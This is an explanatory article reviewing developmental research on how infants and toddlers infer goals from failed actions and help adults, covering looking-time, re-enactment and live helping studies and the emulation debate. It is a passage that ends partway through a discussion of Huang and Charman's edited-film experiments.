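# How infants and young children infer goals from failed attempts and help with them

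## What a failed attempt can show about young children

Developmental psychologists study how infants and toddlers work out what other people are trying to do, and how early they use that understanding to help. In one scene that recurs in this work, an adult drops a marker on the floor, reaches for it and cannot get it. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology's *Study videos* include a clip of this scene from the 2006 experiments by Warneken and Tomasello. *Altruistic helping in human infants and young chimpanzees* (Warneken and Tomasello, 2006) reported from these experiments that 18-month-olds readily help. Nobody tells the toddler what the adult wants, and the toddler never sees the adult get it.

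A goal is the outcome a person acts to bring about, whether or not they succeed. A failed attempt is an action that does not achieve its goal, so an onlooker never sees the intended result. In the marker scene, the adult's goal is to have the marker back in hand, but the toddler sees only an arm in the air and a marker that stays where it fell.

To hand the marker back, a toddler has to see that the adult wants it, see what stands in the way, think of a way to fix the problem, and want to help. Dunfield (2014), in *A construct divided*, sorts these demands into three: recognising that someone has a problem, determining its cause, and having the motivation to help. It helps to count finding a remedy separately from determining the cause, because a toddler could see that a closed cupboard is stopping an adult with full hands and still not think of opening the door.

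A child who falls short on even one of these demands will probably not help, so helping is much stronger evidence of what a child can do than not helping is of what a child can't. A toddler who brings the marker back, and does so only when the adult needs it, has probably met all four demands. But a toddler might stay put because any one of the demands was too hard, or because they are wary of a stranger. Low rates of helping at some age therefore do not, on their own, show that children of that age misread the goal.

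### Why failure tells more than success

Three toddlers who watch an adult reach down and pick up a marker might each register something different. One might register only how the adult's arm moves, another only what happens to the marker, and the third the adult's goal. All three could reproduce the event equally well because the movement, the result and the goal coincide, so a psychologist could not tell the toddlers apart by their behaviour.

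When an adult reaches for a marker and fails to get it, a toddler who follows only movements sees a hand close on air and might copy that. A toddler who follows only results sees a marker lie still, which suggests nothing to do. Only a toddler who follows goals has a reason to put the marker in the adult's hand. Brandone and Wellman (2009), in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, applied this reasoning to infants in the first year. They argued that when an action fails, the actor's movements do not show the goal, so an infant who identifies the goal must understand that goals exist apart from the actions they lead to. Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, had already used the same logic to design a test for toddlers.

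Researchers can also use failed attempts to compare two scenes with the same result but different goals. A baby may not get a toy because an adult is teasing or because the adult keeps dropping it. Behne and colleagues (2005), in *Unwilling versus unable*, compared infants' patience in the two cases.

A child who completes an adult's failed attempt may not have inferred the adult's goal, because the object's shape alone may suggest the right action. Psychologists call this an affordance. It is also unclear how much the child understands about the adult's mind. Meltzoff distinguishes the end state of a physical movement, the goal of an act, and the actor's intention, which is a mental state. He argued that toddlers go beyond physical end states, but he left open whether they think about intentions or only about what acts are for. A toddler could know that reaching is for getting things without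 attributing an intention to the adult.

The evidence in the marker scene is also thin. A person stretching out an arm may want the marker, but may also want to touch the floor, point at a stain or ease a stiff shoulder. A toddler who concludes that the person wants the marker is adding an assumption to what the scene shows. An assumption that a learner brings to the evidence, and that favours some conclusions over others, is called an inductive bias. Children also rely on one when they learn words. When a parent points at a rabbit and says "rabbit", the child usually takes the word as a name for the whole animal, although the parent could just as well be pointing at the ears, the fur or the colour. This assumption will sometimes mislead the child, but without some such assumption the child could not learn the word from one example, or perhaps even from a hundred.

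Where infants get their assumptions about people is an open question. In *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, Woo and colleagues (2023) describe a centuries-old philosophical view that knowledge starts in sensation and movement, which suggests that infants may learn what reaching is for by reaching. In *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action*, Robson and Kuhlmeier (2016) review evidence that practice matters, but they note that it cannot explain why infants also attribute goals to non-human agents and to actions that no human body could perform.

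### Helping, sharing and comforting

Instrumental helping means acting so that another person can reach a practical goal. Psychologists class it, along with sharing and comforting, as prosocial behaviour, meaning acts that benefit someone else. Dunfield distinguishes the three by the other person's problem. Helping responds to difficulty completing an action, sharing to the lack of a wanted resource, and comforting to distress.

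Small changes to the marker scene put it in a different category. If the toddler is drawing with the only marker and gives it up because the adult has none, the toddler is sharing and has to go without. If the adult bursts into tears and the toddler pats the adult's arm, the toddler is comforting the adult. The response has to fit the problem. In Dunfield's example, a person who is upset from hunger needs food, while a person who is too upset to eat needs company first.

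Researchers disagree about how closely helping, sharing and comforting are related in the same child. Dunfield cites work with two- to four-year-olds who responded fairly consistently to one kind of need, but whose responses to different kinds did not correlate. Paz, Davidov and colleagues (2023), in *Prosocial behavior in toddlerhood and early childhood*, followed 151 Israeli children and found partial links between the three behaviors at both 18 and 36 months, with modest continuity over time. They conclude that the three are distinct but related. On either view, a toddler's readiness to fetch a marker is weak evidence about whether the child will share a snack.

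Helping also varies in how much prompting it takes. It is spontaneous when nobody has asked for it in words, and requested when someone has. Paz and colleagues treat the difference as a continuum, because an adult who says nothing can still prompt the child by looking at the child, then at the marker, and back. At the most prompted end, where the adult gives a direct instruction, helping becomes more like obedience.

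### Three kinds of test

Most of the evidence comes from looking-time studies, re-enactment procedures and live helping tasks. All three depend on a control condition that uses the same objects and similar movements but removes the unmet goal, or at least the feature under test. If children behave the same way in both conditions, the goal does not explain their behavior.

Looking-time studies suit infants too young to fetch anything. An infant watches one event repeatedly until interest drops to a preset level, and then sees new events. A longer look at one of them indicates that the infant has noticed a change. Suppose an infant has watched a hand repeatedly reach for a ball and never for the bear beside it. The experimenter then swaps the toys' positions. The hand now takes either a new path to the ball or the old path to the bear, so each event changes the path or the toy but not both.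 An infant who has learned only the movement should look longer at the new path, whereas an infant who has linked the reach to the ball should look longer when the hand goes to the bear.

These studies tend to be small. Oakes (2017) notes in *Sample Size, Statistical Power, and False Conclusions in Infant Looking-Time Research* that many have 8 to 12 infants per group and few have more than 24. Most published studies therefore have low statistical power, or a poor chance of detecting a real effect, and false findings accumulate in the literature. Some infants also drop out or are excluded. In one experiment from *Core Intuitions of Psychological Non-Contradiction* (2026), the researchers kept 32 nine-month-olds and excluded 17 others, seven for fussiness and six because of experimenters' errors.

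A long look is harder to interpret. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) point out in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* that it might reflect surprise, interest, confusion or preference, and that most tasks cannot distinguish these. They write for ManyBabies, a consortium that repeats infant studies across many laboratories. Its first project, with 67 laboratories, confirmed that infants on average prefer the sing-song speech adults use with babies, though a handful of the laboratories found the opposite preference. Larger samples make the average more precise without making the measurement of any one baby more reliable.

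There is now somewhat less reason to worry that infants look longer at "unexpected" events simply because those events look new, as sceptics have long suspected. Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, pooled 76 published and unpublished studies and concluded that visual novelty and unexpectedness affect looking separately. According to OneNeuro (2024), a neuroscience group at Johns Hopkins University, age best predicted how long infants looked at unexpected events, while how quickly they had grown bored earlier best predicted how long they looked at visually new ones. This supports the method in general but doesn't show that any particular experiment is sound. Other measures have not provided an easy cross-check. *No clear evidence for a domain-general violation of expectation effect* (2025) looked for a general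 sign of surprise in the pupils of 9- to 10-month-olds and did not clearly find one.

In the re-enactment procedure, a child watches an adult try and fail to do something with an unfamiliar object, then receives the object, and the experimenter records what the child does with it. Meltzoff used two controls. Some children got the objects with no demonstration, which shows how often toddlers perform the intended action on their own or because of an affordance. Others watched the adult handle the objects for just as long without trying to do the action, which controls for the possibility that toddlers explore a toy more eagerly after an adult has touched it.

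A child's action is easier to interpret than a glance, but it requires dexterity. One of Meltzoff's five objects was hard for 18-month-olds to handle even after they had seen the adult succeed with it, so a child who failed with it may have understood the goal but lacked the dexterity to achieve it. His main experiment also had only ten children per group. The procedure provides evidence about whether a child understood the goal, but it does not test whether the child wanted to help, because a child can finish the adult's action without intending to help.

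In live helping tasks, an adult runs into a practical problem in front of a child, who is free to step in or ignore it. *Varieties of altruism in children and chimpanzees* (Warneken and Tomasello, 2009) explains that older studies of toddlers tidying up or mending toys lacked a control, so the toddlers might have joined in for fun. To control for this, the adult either drops a pen by accident or throws it down on purpose. The pen hits the floor both times, so a child who just likes fetching things should fetch it both times. *The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour* (2024), a review, cites experiments in Brazil, Canada, Germany, India and Peru in which children from the second year onwards helped when there was a problem and did little or nothing when there was none.

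A drawback of live tasks is that adults have to act the scene the same way every time. Paz and colleagues' experimenters were supposed to look at a dropped pen for 15 seconds before reaching for it, but with 61 of 147 toddlers, some reached straight away. This made no detectable difference to helping. Settings also vary. In *Helping Infants to Help*, Vreden, Köster and colleagues (2026) tested infants outdoors in family compounds in rural Uganda, in a primary school in a Ugandan city, and in homes in the United Kingdom. Even when adults act the scene perfectly, the toddler's motive is unclear, because a toddler might return a pen out of concern for the adult, for the pleasure of company, or to see the job finished.

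### Ages at which researchers have reported each ability

The reported ages below are approximate and not settled. They describe groups, and many children in a group that succeeds overall do not show the ability when tested.

| Ability | Reported age | Kind of test | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links a successful reach to a particular object | About 5 to 6 months, with mixed results earlier | Looking time | Robson and Kuhlmeier; Woo and colleagues |
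| Shows more patience with an adult who cannot hand over a toy than with one who will not | 9 months, but not 6 | Live interaction | Behne and colleagues |
| Recognises the goal of a failed reach | 10 months, but not 8 | Looking time | Brandone and Wellman |
| Hands over an object that an adult cannot reach | 14 to 18 months | Live helping | Warneken and Tomasello |
| Completes an action that an adult tried and failed to do | 18 months | Re-enactment | Meltzoff |
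| Shares without an explicit prompt | About 24 months | Live sharing | Dunfield |
| Picks up a dropped object that the adult has not missed | 30 months | Live helping | Dunfield |
| Comforts someone in distress | From the second year, but much less often than helping | Live interaction | Paz and colleagues |

The order of the rows partly reflects what the tests require children to do. A baby can look at a screen long before it can carry a pen across a room. Some of the ages also reflect which children the researchers tested. Meltzoff tested only 18-month-olds, so his result doesn't show that younger children lack the ability. When a small group of infants shows no effect, they may lack the ability, or the study may have been too weak to detect it.

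Brandone and Wellman tested infants on successful and failed reaches with the same method. The 8-month-olds recognised the goal of a successful reach but showed no sign of recognising the goal of a failed one, while the 10- and 12-month-olds recognised both. The shared method makes the younger infants' results harder to attribute to a difference in testing.

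## How infants recognise a goal that was not reached

Most research on how infants interpret reaching builds on Amanda Woodward's 1998 experiment, in which a hand repeatedly grasped one of two toys and the toys then swapped places. According to *Do as I do* (Hamlin, Hallinan and Woodward, 2008), 6-month-olds looked longer when the hand grasped the other toy, but not when it took a new path to the same toy. *Three-Year-Olds' Understanding of Desire Reports Is Robust to Conflict* describes the same pattern in 5- and 9-month-olds, though the result was weaker in the 5-month-olds.

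Woodward's controls are evidence against the possibility that the hand merely drew infants' attention to one toy, so that they noticed when it touched the other. Infants did not look longer at the switch when a mechanical grasper replaced the hand or, in a 1999 study, when a person rested the back of a hand on a toy, a movement that infants seldom see. Touching a toy is therefore not enough to make infants look longer at the switch. But infants have seen many grasps by the age of 6 months, and may simply have learned that grasping hands go with particular objects. They do not seem to start out with that expectation. Woo and colleagues found that infants too young to reach for things themselves already treat a reach as having some purpose, but have no fixed expectation about whether the person is after the object or the place.

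In Woodward's test, the hand always grasps the toy, so an infant could pass by remembering what the hand ended up holding. The test therefore cannot show whether infants would know what the person wanted if the hand failed to grasp the toy.

Researchers can hide the result of an action by stopping the film early. Robson and Kuhlmeier describe an experiment in which 6- and 9-month-olds watched a video of a person starting to reach towards one of two objects. The video stopped after the hand had passed the halfway point, and the infants then saw two still pictures at once, one of the person holding the object in line with the reach and one of the person holding the other object. The infants looked longer at the picture with the other object. They had evidently worked out where the hand was going, though they could have done that by extending the line of the arm. An interrupted reach also differs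 from a failed one, because nothing in the video suggests that the person would have missed.

### A reach that falls short

For *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, Brandone and Wellman filmed a man who looks over a barrier at a ball, then reaches for it in an arc over the barrier. Each infant repeatedly watched one of two versions. In one, he grasps the ball and brings it back to his chest. In the other, his hand stops just short of the ball, hovers and comes back empty, and he looks down at it with a disappointed face.

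The barrier then disappeared. In both test events the man got the ball, either by reaching straight for it or by swinging his arm through the same arc as before, although nothing was now in the way. Infants who had learned only how the arm moves should have looked longer at the straight reach, because the arc was already familiar. Infants who had understood that the man was after the ball should have looked longer at the arc, at least if infants expect people to take the easiest route to what they want.

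The 10- and 12-month-olds looked longer at the needless arc even when they had only seen the man fail to get the ball. The 8-month-olds did so only after seeing him succeed. After failed reaches, they looked about equally at the two events.

The 8-month-olds saw the arm curve over nothing in both conditions, but looked longer at this arc only after the man had succeeded. This is some evidence against the possibility that the movement just looks odd, whatever an infant has seen before. The older infants looked longer at the arc in both conditions, so for them the comparison of success with failure does not rule out a general interest in odd movements.

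The man's face is another possible cue. Infants could have seen from his disappointed expression that something had gone wrong, but not what he had wanted. His glance at the ball before he reached may have been a better clue to his goal. Because the ball was the only object, infants could not learn whether he preferred it to another. This may not matter much, since *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers* argues that infants can reason about an agent's goal without knowing the agent's preference.

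The 8-month-olds' result also has a fairly mundane explanation. Both test events showed the man getting the ball, which infants who had watched him miss had not seen before. That big change could have masked a smaller interest in how his arm moved.

### What infants expect while the hand is still moving

Looking times show how infants interpret an action after it ends. Brandone, Horwitz and colleagues, in *Infants' goal anticipation during failed and successful reaching actions* (2014), studied what infants expect while the action is under way. In earlier brain recordings, nine-month-olds had shown activity linked to movement when they saw a grasping hand disappear behind a screen, but not when the hand was plainly reaching for nothing. Brandone and colleagues considered this only indirect evidence of prediction, so they tracked infants' eyes instead.

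Twenty-eight infants aged 8 months, 28 aged 10 months and 25 undergraduates watched the barrier videos. Each participant saw either the successful or the failed version ten times. A look at the ball counted as anticipatory if it began before the hand came within about two centimetres of the ball on the screen, the closest it got in the failed version.

On the first trial, only the undergraduates looked ahead to the ball. The infants apparently had to see the whole action once first. After that, infants of both ages who watched the man succeed looked ahead more and more often. Among infants who watched him miss, the 10-month-olds looked ahead on the second to fourth trials, then less and less. The 8-month-olds who watched him miss never reliably looked ahead to the ball, and when they did look at it, they looked late.

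Slow reactions are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The 8-month-olds looked ahead in the successful version, even though a small difference in the timing of the videos gave infants 433 milliseconds longer to do so in the failed version.

The 10-month-olds' decline does not look like boredom either. Over the last three trials, the 10-month-olds and adults watching successes still looked at the ball 82% of the time. For those watching misses, the figure fell from 69% early on to 33%. Brandone and colleagues infer that infants were revising their expectations about both the action and the man's goal. The inference about the goal seems doubtful. The adults' looks declined as well, and an adult who has watched a man miss a ball seven times presumably still thinks he wants it but no longer expects him to get it. Looking ahead measures the outcome a viewer predicts, so once failure is predictable,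 it is a poor guide to the goal the viewer attributes to the man.

Infants might also have learned only where the hand usually goes, and looked at the ball because it was the most interesting thing nearby. Cannon and Woodward tested this idea for successful reaches in 2012. Their 11-month-olds saw a hand repeatedly grasp one of two toys. After the toys swapped places, the infants looked ahead to the toy the hand had grasped before, not to its old location. The same test is not possible with the failed reaches over the barrier, because they involved a single ball that stayed in one place.

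Southgate and Csibra point out in *Inferring the Outcome of an Ongoing Novel Action at 13 Months* that repetition is a problem for most infant studies, because an infant who has seen an action many times may recognise it without being able to work out the goal of a new one. The researchers therefore showed 13-month-olds a single animated chase. Brandone and colleagues list this experiment among those in which infants interpreted an incomplete or failed action in terms of a goal they had not seen achieved.

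It is unclear why 10-month-olds succeed where 8-month-olds do not. Brandone and colleagues favour the explanation that the older infants have begun to see behaviour as driven by what people have in mind, while the younger ones still need to see an outcome to identify a goal. They also consider that 10-month-olds may be better at reaching around barriers, or may have more experience of watching people use their hands. Neither kind of experience easily explains why 8-month-olds follow a successful reach but not a failed one, since the man reaches over the barrier in much the same way in both. A failed reach may be harder to follow, so it remains possible that 8-month-olds are held back by a general limit on how much they can process.

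### Seven-month-olds and the toy out of reach

Hamlin and colleagues had already reported that 7-month-old infants can identify the goal of a failed reach. They tested this by letting infants choose between two toys. An experimenter sat across a table from the infant, with the toys between them, out of reach of both. She looked at the infant, turned to one toy and stretched out her arm towards it, opening and closing her hand for five seconds as if struggling to get it. She then pushed the tray of toys to the infant and said it was the infant's turn. Each infant did this six times, with new toys each time.

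If infants chose at random, they would pick the experimenter's toy half the time. The table gives the results for this condition and four others, each with 16 infants. The last column shows how much longer infants looked at the experimenter's toy than at the other toy while she acted, which measures how strongly her action drew their attention.

| What the experimenter did | Infants chose the same toy | Extra looking at that toy beforehand |
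|---|---|---|
| Grasped the toy | 63% of trials | 2.7 seconds |
| Rested the back of her hand on the toy | 51% | 2.7 seconds |
| Reached in vain, opening and closing her hand | 66% | 4.0 seconds |
| Reached in vain, holding her hand still | 67% | 2.6 seconds |
| Pointed at the toy | 42% | 2.4 seconds |

Hamlin and colleagues used pointing as a control because earlier work suggested that infants do not understand it as directed at an object until 9 to 12 months. Infants who saw the experimenter reach for a toy without getting it chose that toy about two times in three, while those who saw her point chose at about chance.

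The struggling hand drew more attention to the toy than the pointing finger did, which could have explained the result. Hamlin and colleagues therefore added the condition in which the hand stayed still. The motionless hand drew about as much attention to the toy as pointing did, and infants still chose that toy about two times in three. Within each group, infants who had looked longer at the experimenter's toy were not reliably more likely to choose it.

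A subtler possibility is that seeing someone reach for a toy activates an infant's own plan for reaching, since seven-month-olds reach for things constantly. The infant may then take the same toy without considering what the experimenter wanted. Hamlin and colleagues mention evidence that people use some of the same mental processes to perceive actions and to perform them, but they leave open how far this guided the infants' choices. They predict that older infants who have begun to point would choose the toy that an adult points at. That result would fit a link between perceiving and performing actions, but it could also mean that these infants had come to understand pointing.

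Differences in what the two tests demand may help explain why 7-month-olds succeeded in Hamlin's test while 8-month-olds had difficulty with the barrier test. In Hamlin's test, the infant sees a real person's arm extended straight towards one of two toys, and only has to take one. The infant does not need to notice that the reach failed, and a motionless hand worked as well as a struggling one. In the barrier test, the infant has to make sense of a roundabout movement that never reaches the ball, remember it, and then judge the same movement in a changed scene. Infants may be able to connect an outstretched hand with its target by about 7 months, but need a few more months before they can use that connection to explain an unfamiliar or awkward action. Hamlin and colleagues similarly suggest that younger infants may need more support to work out the goal of an incomplete action, but may not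 differ in kind from older children.

Other work also suggests that infants can interpret failed actions before 10 months. Brandone and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Hamlin, Newman and Wynn as further evidence that infants in their first year can infer the goal of a failed action without having seen it achieved. Researchers have since begun to rely on this ability to study other questions. In *Core Intuitions of Psychological Non-Contradiction*, 9-month-olds watched one hand line up three blocks and reach for a fourth before a second hand blocked the reach. The study tested whether infants expect a single person not to thwart his or her own goals, which assumes that infants can tell what the first hand was reaching to do. The baseline film showed the same movements with the fourth block edited out, so the second hand still got in the way but no longer kept the first hand from a block.

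### Telling a failure from a refusal

Behne and colleagues tested whether infants distinguish an adult who tries to give them a toy but fails, and so could use some help, from one who is teasing. A woman handed infants toys one after another, but occasionally kept one back or failed to hand it over. Sometimes she was unwilling to give the toy, and teased the infant with it or played with it herself. At other times she was unable to, for instance because she dropped it by accident.

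Infants of 9, 12 and 18 months were more impatient with the unwilling woman, reaching more, looking away more, or banging. Six-month-olds showed no such difference. The researchers concluded that infants first begin to understand goal-directed action at around 9 months.

In this study, both reaching for a toy and looking away from it count as impatience, although they are nearly opposite responses. That is defensible, since a frustrated infant might either demand the toy or give up on it. But the measure is better evidence that infants reacted differently to the two situations than of what they felt.

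Unwilling and unable adults also differ in ways that have little to do with their goals. A teasing adult holds the toy up and pulls it back, while a clumsy one lets it roll off, so infants might be responding to how the toy moves or to the adult's expression. Behne and colleagues used several forms of unwillingness, which makes it less likely that one peculiar gesture produced the whole effect, though some difference in appearance will always remain. Call, Hare and colleagues found a similar contrast in chimpanzees, which were more active and left sooner when a human was unwilling, rather than unable, to give them food. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* explains that each kind of refusal in that study had two counterparts in which the human was unable to give the food, with closely similar movements of the food and of the human's gaze.

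Brandone and colleagues report that Marsh, Stavropoulos and others extended the finding to 6-month-olds in 2010, so the study that found no difference at 6 months does not establish a lower age limit. These conflicting results do not settle what a typical 6-month-old can do, but they make it hard to argue that infants come to understand goals rather suddenly at 9 months. Woodward's results with successful reaches also count against that view.

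Brandone and colleagues raise a separate doubt, which applies to the older infants too. An infant may grow impatient after seeing how the adult behaved, without having predicted what she would do. The infants in this study had also already received several toys, so they had good reason to think the woman meant to give them the next one. If she had been a stranger who had given them nothing, they would have had less evidence of her aim.

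### Working out why an action failed

To help someone, a child often needs to know why an action failed as well as what it was for. If a toy will not play music, the person may be using it wrongly or the toy may be broken. It makes sense to find someone who knows how the toy works if the person is using it wrongly, and to find another toy if it is broken. Gweon and Schulz (2011), in *16-Month-Olds Rationally Infer Causes of Failed Actions*, studied whether infants make this distinction when their own actions fail.

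In the first experiment, an adult pressed a button on a green toy and it played music. She placed a similar red toy on a cloth that the infant could pull closer. She then gave the infant either the green toy or a yellow one that nobody had tried. Neither toy played for the infants. *Is it me or the world?* (Gweon and Schulz, 2010), an earlier report of this experiment, explains that the button was a dummy. The green toy played only when it was pressed against a hard surface, which pushed in a hidden switch underneath, and the infants' tray had a soft felt cover.

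An infant with the green toy had just seen it work for the adult, which suggested that the infant was doing something wrong. An infant with the yellow toy had never seen it work, so the toy was more likely to be the problem. Accordingly, 64% of the infants with the green toy turned first to their parent for help, typically by handing over the toy, while 79% of those with the yellow toy went first for the red one, by pointing to it, reaching for it or pulling the cloth.

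Parents sat next to their infants and could have influenced them, so the experimenters told them to only smile and nod, and gave them a brochure to read. An observer who could see the parents but not the infants judged that 7% of parents in each group had encouraged the infant to ask for help. Infants in both groups pressed the button about three times each, so neither group seems to have given up sooner. Of the 14 infants who pulled the red toy within reach, 13 pressed its button almost at once, which suggests that they wanted to see whether it would work and did not simply like its colour.

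Gweon and Schulz noted two other possible explanations for the result. Infants with the green toy already had the toy the adult had used, so they may have felt less need for a new one. Or they may have thought the green toy had just broken and wanted their parent to fix it.

In a second experiment, they therefore gave every infant the green toy and varied only what the infant saw beforehand. One group saw a single adult try the toy four times, getting it to play twice and failing twice. Another group saw two adults, each of whom succeeded once and failed once. In both groups, every adult had mixed results, so the toy was probably at fault. A third group saw one adult succeed twice and another fail twice. These infants had reason to think that success depended on the person and that they themselves were doing something wrong.

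In this last group, 68% of infants turned first to their parent, compared with 32% and 29% in the groups with an unreliable toy, where most infants tried to get the red toy. All the infants had the same toy, so neither a wish for the adult's toy nor a general tendency to ask parents for repairs explains the difference. Seeing two people use the toy does not explain it either, because infants who had watched two equally unreliable adults mostly went for the red toy.

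The infants could have done this with a fairly simple strategy of noticing whether the outcome changes with the person or with the object, and then changing whichever seems to matter. They would not need to understand skill or clumsiness, and Gweon and Schulz claim only that infants keep track of how outcomes depend on people and objects. The experiments also do not show whether a 16-month-old who sees an adult struggling with a broken toy would fetch her a better one. But in the second experiment, the infants had to use other people's failures to interpret their own, so by this age they can treat an adult's failed attempt as evidence about what has gone wrong.

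## How toddlers complete what an adult tried to do

By 18 months, children can complete an action that an adult has tried and failed to do three times. Meltzoff tested this with five objects he built so that no child could have seen them before. They were a dumbbell that comes apart, a box with a buzzer that a stick can set off, a loop with a prong to hang it on, a string of beads with a cylinder to drop it into, and a plastic square with a hole that fits over a short dowel.

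Forty 18-month-olds took part, ten in each of four groups. One group watched an adult succeed with each object, and another watched him try and fail. Of the two control groups, one watched him handle the objects neutrally and the other saw no demonstration. The adult repeated each performance three times in about 20 seconds, and the child then had 20 seconds with the object.

The dumbbell is two wooden cubes, each with a plastic tube attached. One tube fits so tightly inside the other that banging the toy on the table will not separate them. In the successful version, the adult grips the cubes and pulls the toy apart. In the failed version, he grips the cubes and pulls, but one hand slips off the end, and on the next try the other hand does, so the toy never comes apart. He doesn't frown or say that anything has gone wrong, so the child has only his repeated effort to go on. In the neutral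 version, he pushes the cubes inwards. Eight of the ten children who saw him fail pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with all ten who saw him succeed, four of ten who saw the neutral version and two of ten who saw no demonstration.

Over all five objects, children completed an average of 4.00 intended acts after watching failed attempts and 3.80 after watching successful ones, a difference well within chance. Children who had seen no demonstration completed 1.20, and those who had seen neutral handling completed 1.00. The children who had watched failures were about as quick as those who had watched successes, taking roughly five seconds compared with four. Eight of ten in this group completed the intended act with the first object, so most did not need practice with failed demonstrations.

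The children could have copied the failures instead. In the neutral group, nine of ten children copied at least one of the adult's aimless movements, and the average child copied between two and three. Meltzoff also arranged the misses so that a child could not find the intended action by continuing a pattern. The stick came down to the left of the button, then to the right, then too high, so a child continuing the pattern would, if anything, bring it down too low.

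### When a machine makes the same movements

In a second experiment, Meltzoff showed the dumbbell to 60 other 18-month-olds. Half watched a woman try to pull it apart and her hands slip off. The other half watched a device with two mechanical arms, worked by a hidden experimenter. Its pincers gripped the cubes, pulled outwards and slid off much as the woman's fingers did. Of the children who watched the woman, 60% pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 10% of those who watched the machine. Children in both groups watched almost continuously, and none fussed or turned to a parent, so boredom or fear probably doesn't explain the difference.

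Seeing the pulling and slipping movements alone therefore does not lead most toddlers to take a dumbbell apart. Meltzoff concluded that toddlers interpret people, but not things, in terms of goals, which fits his wider view that infants understand others as "like me". *Understanding Intentions and Goals*, a teaching page from his institute, I-LABS at the University of Washington, puts the result more strongly, stating that infants who saw the machine fail did not pull the dumbbell apart. In the study, 3 of the 30 who watched the machine did so, compared with 18 of the 30 who watched the woman.

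Later work suggests that an agent need not be human. Johnson, Booth and O'Hearn reported in 2001 that 15-month-olds completed the failed actions of a non-human agent. *Social robots in research on social and cognitive development* (Flatebø, Tran and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 29 studies in which infants or toddlers met robots with eyes. In one, children aged 24 to 35 months recognised what a robot was trying to do when it failed to put beads in a cup, but only if the robot made eye contact. In another, infants aged six and a half months attributed goals to a humanoid robot but not to a featureless box. Meltzoff's device had no face and did not respond to anyone. Toddlers may distinguish things that behave socially, of which people are the most familiar example, from things that do not. The evidence is still patchy because few of the robot studies compared the robot with a human or another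 kind of agent.

A preference for copying people could also explain some of the gap between 60% and 10%. In Flatebø and colleagues' review, toddlers imitated people more often than robots. A child who copies the adult's outward pull on the dumbbell, and happens to keep hold, will separate the halves without thinking about what the adult wanted.

### The case for emulation

Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002) argued in *Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of "Failed Attempts"* that toddlers could do well in Meltzoff's test without reading anyone's intention. Toddlers might instead use emulation, which means reproducing a result after learning from how objects move or end up.

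1. A child who completes a failed attempt does something the adult never did, so the child must be adding something to what the adult showed.
2. The child could be adding an idea of what the adult intended, but could instead be adding knowledge of how the objects fit together.
3. Meltzoff's neutral handling does not rule out the second possibility, because it taught children less about the objects. When the adult failed with the beads, they crossed the rim of the cylinder before falling outside. In the neutral version they fell beside the cylinder without touching it.
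4. If children complete the act just as often after learning about the objects without seeing anyone try, then completing it after a failed attempt is not good evidence that they read intentions.

Huang and colleagues also argued that the emulation account is simpler. It requires a toddler to keep track only of objects, whereas Meltzoff's account requires the toddler to represent what is in the adult's mind as well.

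To test the fourth step, they made copies of Meltzoff's objects and showed them to 40 19-month-olds in London. One group never saw anyone complete the acts. These children saw the objects in their starting position for ten seconds. The experimenter then put up a cardboard screen, completed the act behind it, and removed the screen to show the finished arrangement for another ten seconds. For the box, the screen stayed up and the children only heard the buzzer.

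In a second experiment, with forty 17-month-olds, the researchers tested whether drawing a child's attention to the parts that belong together is enough for the child to complete the intended act. The experimenter held the beads still about a centimetre above the cylinder, or the loop about a centimetre in front of the prong, for ten seconds and then put them back. The dumbbell had no separate parts to bring together, so he held it still by its cubes. The table shows how often children in each group completed the intended act within 20 seconds.

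| What the children saw | Meltzoff, 18 months | Huang and colleagues, 19 months | Huang and colleagues, 17 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| The adult succeeding | 76% | 76% | 70% |
| The adult failing three times | 80% | 54% | 44% |
| The objects before and after, with the action hidden | not tested | 48% | 39% |
| The parts held close together | not tested | not tested | 48% |
| Neutral handling | 20% | 25% | not tested |
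| No demonstration | 24% | not tested | not tested |

The children who had watched failed attempts did not do reliably better in either experiment than those who had seen only what the objects could do.

Huang and colleagues also looked at the first thing each child did with an object, since a child who knows what the adult intended might be expected to do it straight away. Among the 19-month-olds, 60% of first actions were the intended act after a successful demonstration, but only 32% were after failed attempts and 26% when the action had been hidden. Huang and colleagues suggest that the children who watched failed attempts may have been exploring, and came across the intended act as they learned what they could do with the objects.

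### How strong the challenge is

Each group had only ten children, so the lack of a reliable difference between 54% and 48% is weak evidence that the groups performed equally well. In the first experiment, children who had watched failures did reliably better than those who had watched neutral handling, but those who had seen only the before and after states did not. The hidden-action group might have been as good as the failed-attempt group, or no better than the neutral one. The second experiment had neither a neutral group nor a baseline, so we can't tell how often 17-month-olds would have completed the acts anyway. An adult who holds beads over a cylinder for ten seconds may also seem about to drop them in. Huang and colleagues showed each of these scenes only once to make that reading less likely, but could not exclude it.

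The children's first actions can be interpreted another way. A successful demonstration shows both the goal and a movement that achieves it, so a child who has seen only failures may know the goal but still need a moment to find a movement that works. The children's speed also showed a different pattern from the order of their actions. Among the 19-month-olds who completed the act, those who had watched failures took 5.9 seconds on average, almost as fast as the 5.4 seconds after a success, compared with 10.9 seconds after neutral handling.

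These experiments also seem to weaken part of Meltzoff's case. Because toddlers readily copied neutral movements, he had argued that they could also have copied the adult's failures but chose not to. The 19-month-olds in London copied neutral movements in only 6% of their first actions. Meltzoff counted everything a child did in 20 seconds, so the figures are not directly comparable, but toddlers may rarely copy any movement that leads to nothing interesting.

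### Failed attempts with nobody in the picture

The best evidence for emulation comes from Huang and Charman (2005), in *Gradations of emulation learning in infants' imitation of actions on objects*. They filmed an adult using copies of Meltzoff's objects, then edited the films and showed them to 17-month-olds in Taiwan. One version removed the adult during the action, so a stick appeared to rise by itself and press the button. Another removed the stick and left only the adult's moving hands. Children completed the intended act in 64% of trials after seeing the objects move alone, and in 60% after seeing the unedited film. The rate was 30% after they saw only the hands move, which was not reliably higher than the 16% among children who saw no action.

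Huang and Charman then removed the adult from films of failed attempts. The stick now rose by itself and came down beside the button without pressing it. These films showed neither the result nor anyone trying to bring it about, but children still completed the act in 56% of trials, compared with 60% when the objects moved by themselves to the finished position.

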